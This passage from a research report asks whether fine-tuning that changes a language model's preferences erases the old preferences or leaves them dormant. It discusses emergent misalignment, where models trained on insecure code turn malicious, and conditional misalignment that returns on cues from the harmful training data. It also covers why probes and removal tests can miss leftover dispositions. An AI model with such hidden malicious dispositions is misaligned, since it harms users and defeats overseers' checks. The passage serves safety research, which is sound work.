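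The form of the retraining data also matters. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), forgotten answers came back after training on sentences of the same form about different people or things, but not after training on the same subjects in another format. Retraining on unrelated A-or-B choices would therefore be a useful control in a preference study.

Slow relearning can be misleading. In the grammar experiments, the networks that Luo and colleagues fine-tuned relearned most suppressed rules much faster than a new network learned them, though long fine-tuning removed this advantage. But they relearned the bottom-level rules more slowly than a new network did.

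Fast relearning is also ambiguous evidence of a leftover preference. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that aligned models return quickly to their pretraining behaviour when further training pushes them that way, but that behaviour may also be easy to learn from scratch. A behaviour can also return without the network rebuilding its old mechanism. When refusals came back in the models of Glass and colleagues, the new weight changes along the refusal direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the original weights there.

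### Turning an earlier disposition back up

Some of the most suggestive evidence about dispositions comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad advice or insecure code makes it malicious on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after such training. Several features that became more active were related to unpleasant characters, and the strongest, the "toxic persona" feature, could make the original model malicious.

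OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most. Many of those most effective at reducing malicious answers related to answering questions and giving advice. The feature whose activity fell most is normally most active on the marker that opens each assistant reply, so the paper calls it the assistant persona feature. Adding it back at every token reduced malicious answers to below 1% in all the misaligned models, while incoherent answers stayed below 1%. The other features that reduced malicious answers made the models less coherent.

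The restored feature is a single direction, added with the same strength for every question, so it can't contain the answers to many different questions or a ranking of options. The fine-tuned models must therefore have kept most of what they needed to give ordinary, harmless replies. Training seems to have weakened an earlier disposition without erasing it.

Steering with this feature may instead make answers less malicious because it pushes replies towards clear, neutral, practical advice, and text in that style is rarely malicious. It might have the same effect on a model that had never been a helpful assistant. OpenAI doesn't report that comparison, and the score measures only how malicious the answers are. A stronger test would be to restore the feature in a model like the Qwen sadist, repeat the choices between tasks, and check whether each task's old utility returns.

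Turning these features down in the original model did little to make it malicious. OpenAI concludes that the unpleasant characters' features cause the bad behaviour and the assistant features protect against it. A preference edit might similarly weaken an old influence on choices and strengthen a new one. If so, removing the new influence could be enough to bring back the old choices.

The 2025 paper also includes a relearning test. The researchers took a GPT-4o model that had become malicious after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it for 35 steps on about 120 examples of secure code. Malicious answers fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. Neither dataset shows how to answer a question about ruling the world, so the model probably recovered an earlier disposition instead of learning a new one.

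Some other kinds of bad behaviour hadn't fully returned to normal after 180 steps of training on secure code. The malicious disposition left its own trace after the training on health advice. The toxic persona feature was still more active than in the original model, and the model wrote more insecure code than the one that had trained on secure code.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) suggests that traces of an old preference can affect behaviour. It tested models after three treatments for emergent misalignment, including further training on harmless data. Some treated models gave no malicious answers on standard tests but still gave them when the prompt contained cues from the harmful training data, though less often than untreated models did.

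### Live, dormant or descriptive

If a fine-tuned model's activations still reveal its old preferences, those preferences could be live, dormant or descriptive. A live preference still affects some of the model's choices. A dormant one doesn't affect them now but would again after a little retraining. A descriptive one is only information about what some other model or character likes.

| Reading | Result that would identify it |
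|---|---|
| Live | Removing the old utilities from the edited model's activations changes some of its choices |
| Dormant | Removing them changes no choices, but retraining on some old choices brings back others faster than in a twin |
| Descriptive | Removing them changes no choices and the twin relearns just as fast, but the model gets worse at predicting what the original model would choose |

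In this report's terms, a dormant preference is suppressed and a descriptive one has been replaced. If a preference is still live, the edit didn't fully work.

An old preference that still affects choices is easy to miss because the new utilities are fitted to the model's current choices. They already include any influence the old preference has on the prompts used for fitting. This is another reason to test on other prompts, such as longer tasks or prompts with cues from the earlier training.

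*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites work showing that a removal test must remove all of the target information and leave unrelated information alone. Removing the main utility direction barely changed Gemma's choices, probably because the model could use other directions, so a null result after removing one direction would not rule out an old preference that still affects choices. If fine-tuning reused the old direction for the new preferences, removing it would disrupt those too, and choices could change even if the old preferences no longer had any effect. The researcher should therefore remove only the part of the signal that the new utilities don't predict, and check that the choices shift away from the old preferences.

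Steering the original model can't distinguish between the three interpretations, because it only tests what a direction does before fine-tuning. Comparing a probe's predictions with a model's answers can't either, because the predictions could closely match the old choices even if the probe reads a representation that describes the old preferences without affecting choices.

If a probe does better on the edited model than on its twin, the difference at least can't be explained by the most ordinary kind of descriptive knowledge, which is what both models learned about assistants' tastes from general text.

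### Replacement without erasure

One objection to this research is that replacing a preference doesn't require erasing it. Unlearning does require erasure, because a company that has to delete someone's personal data hasn't done so if the data are still in the network. A preference edit is meant to change what a model chooses. If the edited model chooses the kayak in every situation, a record of its old preference for money does no harm, and a developer may even want the model to retain information about how other assistants behave.

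The objection is right about descriptive preferences, and it is a good reason not to conclude from a successful probe that the edit failed. But it depends on the new choices holding in every situation, including after further training. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) proves that two models with identical outputs can diverge after a single training step if their activations differ.

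A small example shows how. Suppose an edited model and its twin each turn a pair of activations into a score with the weights (1, 0). In the edited model, the second activation is a leftover of the old utilities: +1 for the $5,000 and a car, and −1 for the kayak. In the twin, it is always 0. The first activation is 1 for every option in both models, so every option scores 1. One training step then raises the score of the $5,000 by adding a tenth of its activations to the weights. The new weights are (1.1, 0.1) in the edited model and (1.1, 0) in the twin:

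| Option | Both models before | Edited model after | Twin after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Car | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Kayak | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The step involved only the $5,000, but it also put the car's score back above the kayak's in the edited model. The twin still scores all three equally. In general, a step on one option changes another option's score in proportion to the dot product of their activations. Two models with the same outputs will still have the same outputs after every such step only if all these dot products match.

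The proof covers only updates to the final layer, and the experiments use image classifiers. In these classifiers, too, the features affected performance on a later task. Dolgova and colleagues removed a fifth of the training images, froze each network's features and trained a new final layer to recognise flowers. The retrained network reached 90.3% accuracy. Networks from eight unlearning methods reached between 75.5% and 89.7%, and accuracy was generally lower for those that lacked more of the retrained network's features.

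Dolgova and colleagues also construct a case in which deleting a tiny fraction of the data leads a retrained network to learn a feature the original never learned. An edited model could therefore differ from its twin because it lacks something the twin learned. So a difference after further training is evidence of a leftover preference only if the edited model moves towards its old choices.

### When a probe finds nothing

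A failed linear probe doesn't show that an edit has replaced the old preference, because the probe can miss information that the rest of the network can use. Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1, and the model used to like an option whenever their signs matched. If all four combinations are equally common, neither activation correlates with the old preference, and neither does any weighted sum of the two. A later layer could still recover the preference by multiplying the two activations.

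Something like this has happened with unlearned knowledge. The WMDP probes had failed on the RMU version of Zephyr, but when Deeb and Roger retrained that model on some of the hazardous questions, it recovered most of its lost accuracy on others. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied an image model that counts objects. Probes could recover little about the count from some middle-layer activations, but copying those activations from one image to another changed the model's answer. More generally, Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, found that models that behave almost identically can differ greatly in what probes detect.

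A relearning test can fail in the same way. Deeb and Roger point out that if each fact were hidden in a different part of a network, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. Similarly, if an edit suppressed each old choice separately, retraining on the choice between $5,000 and a kayak might reveal nothing about the rest.
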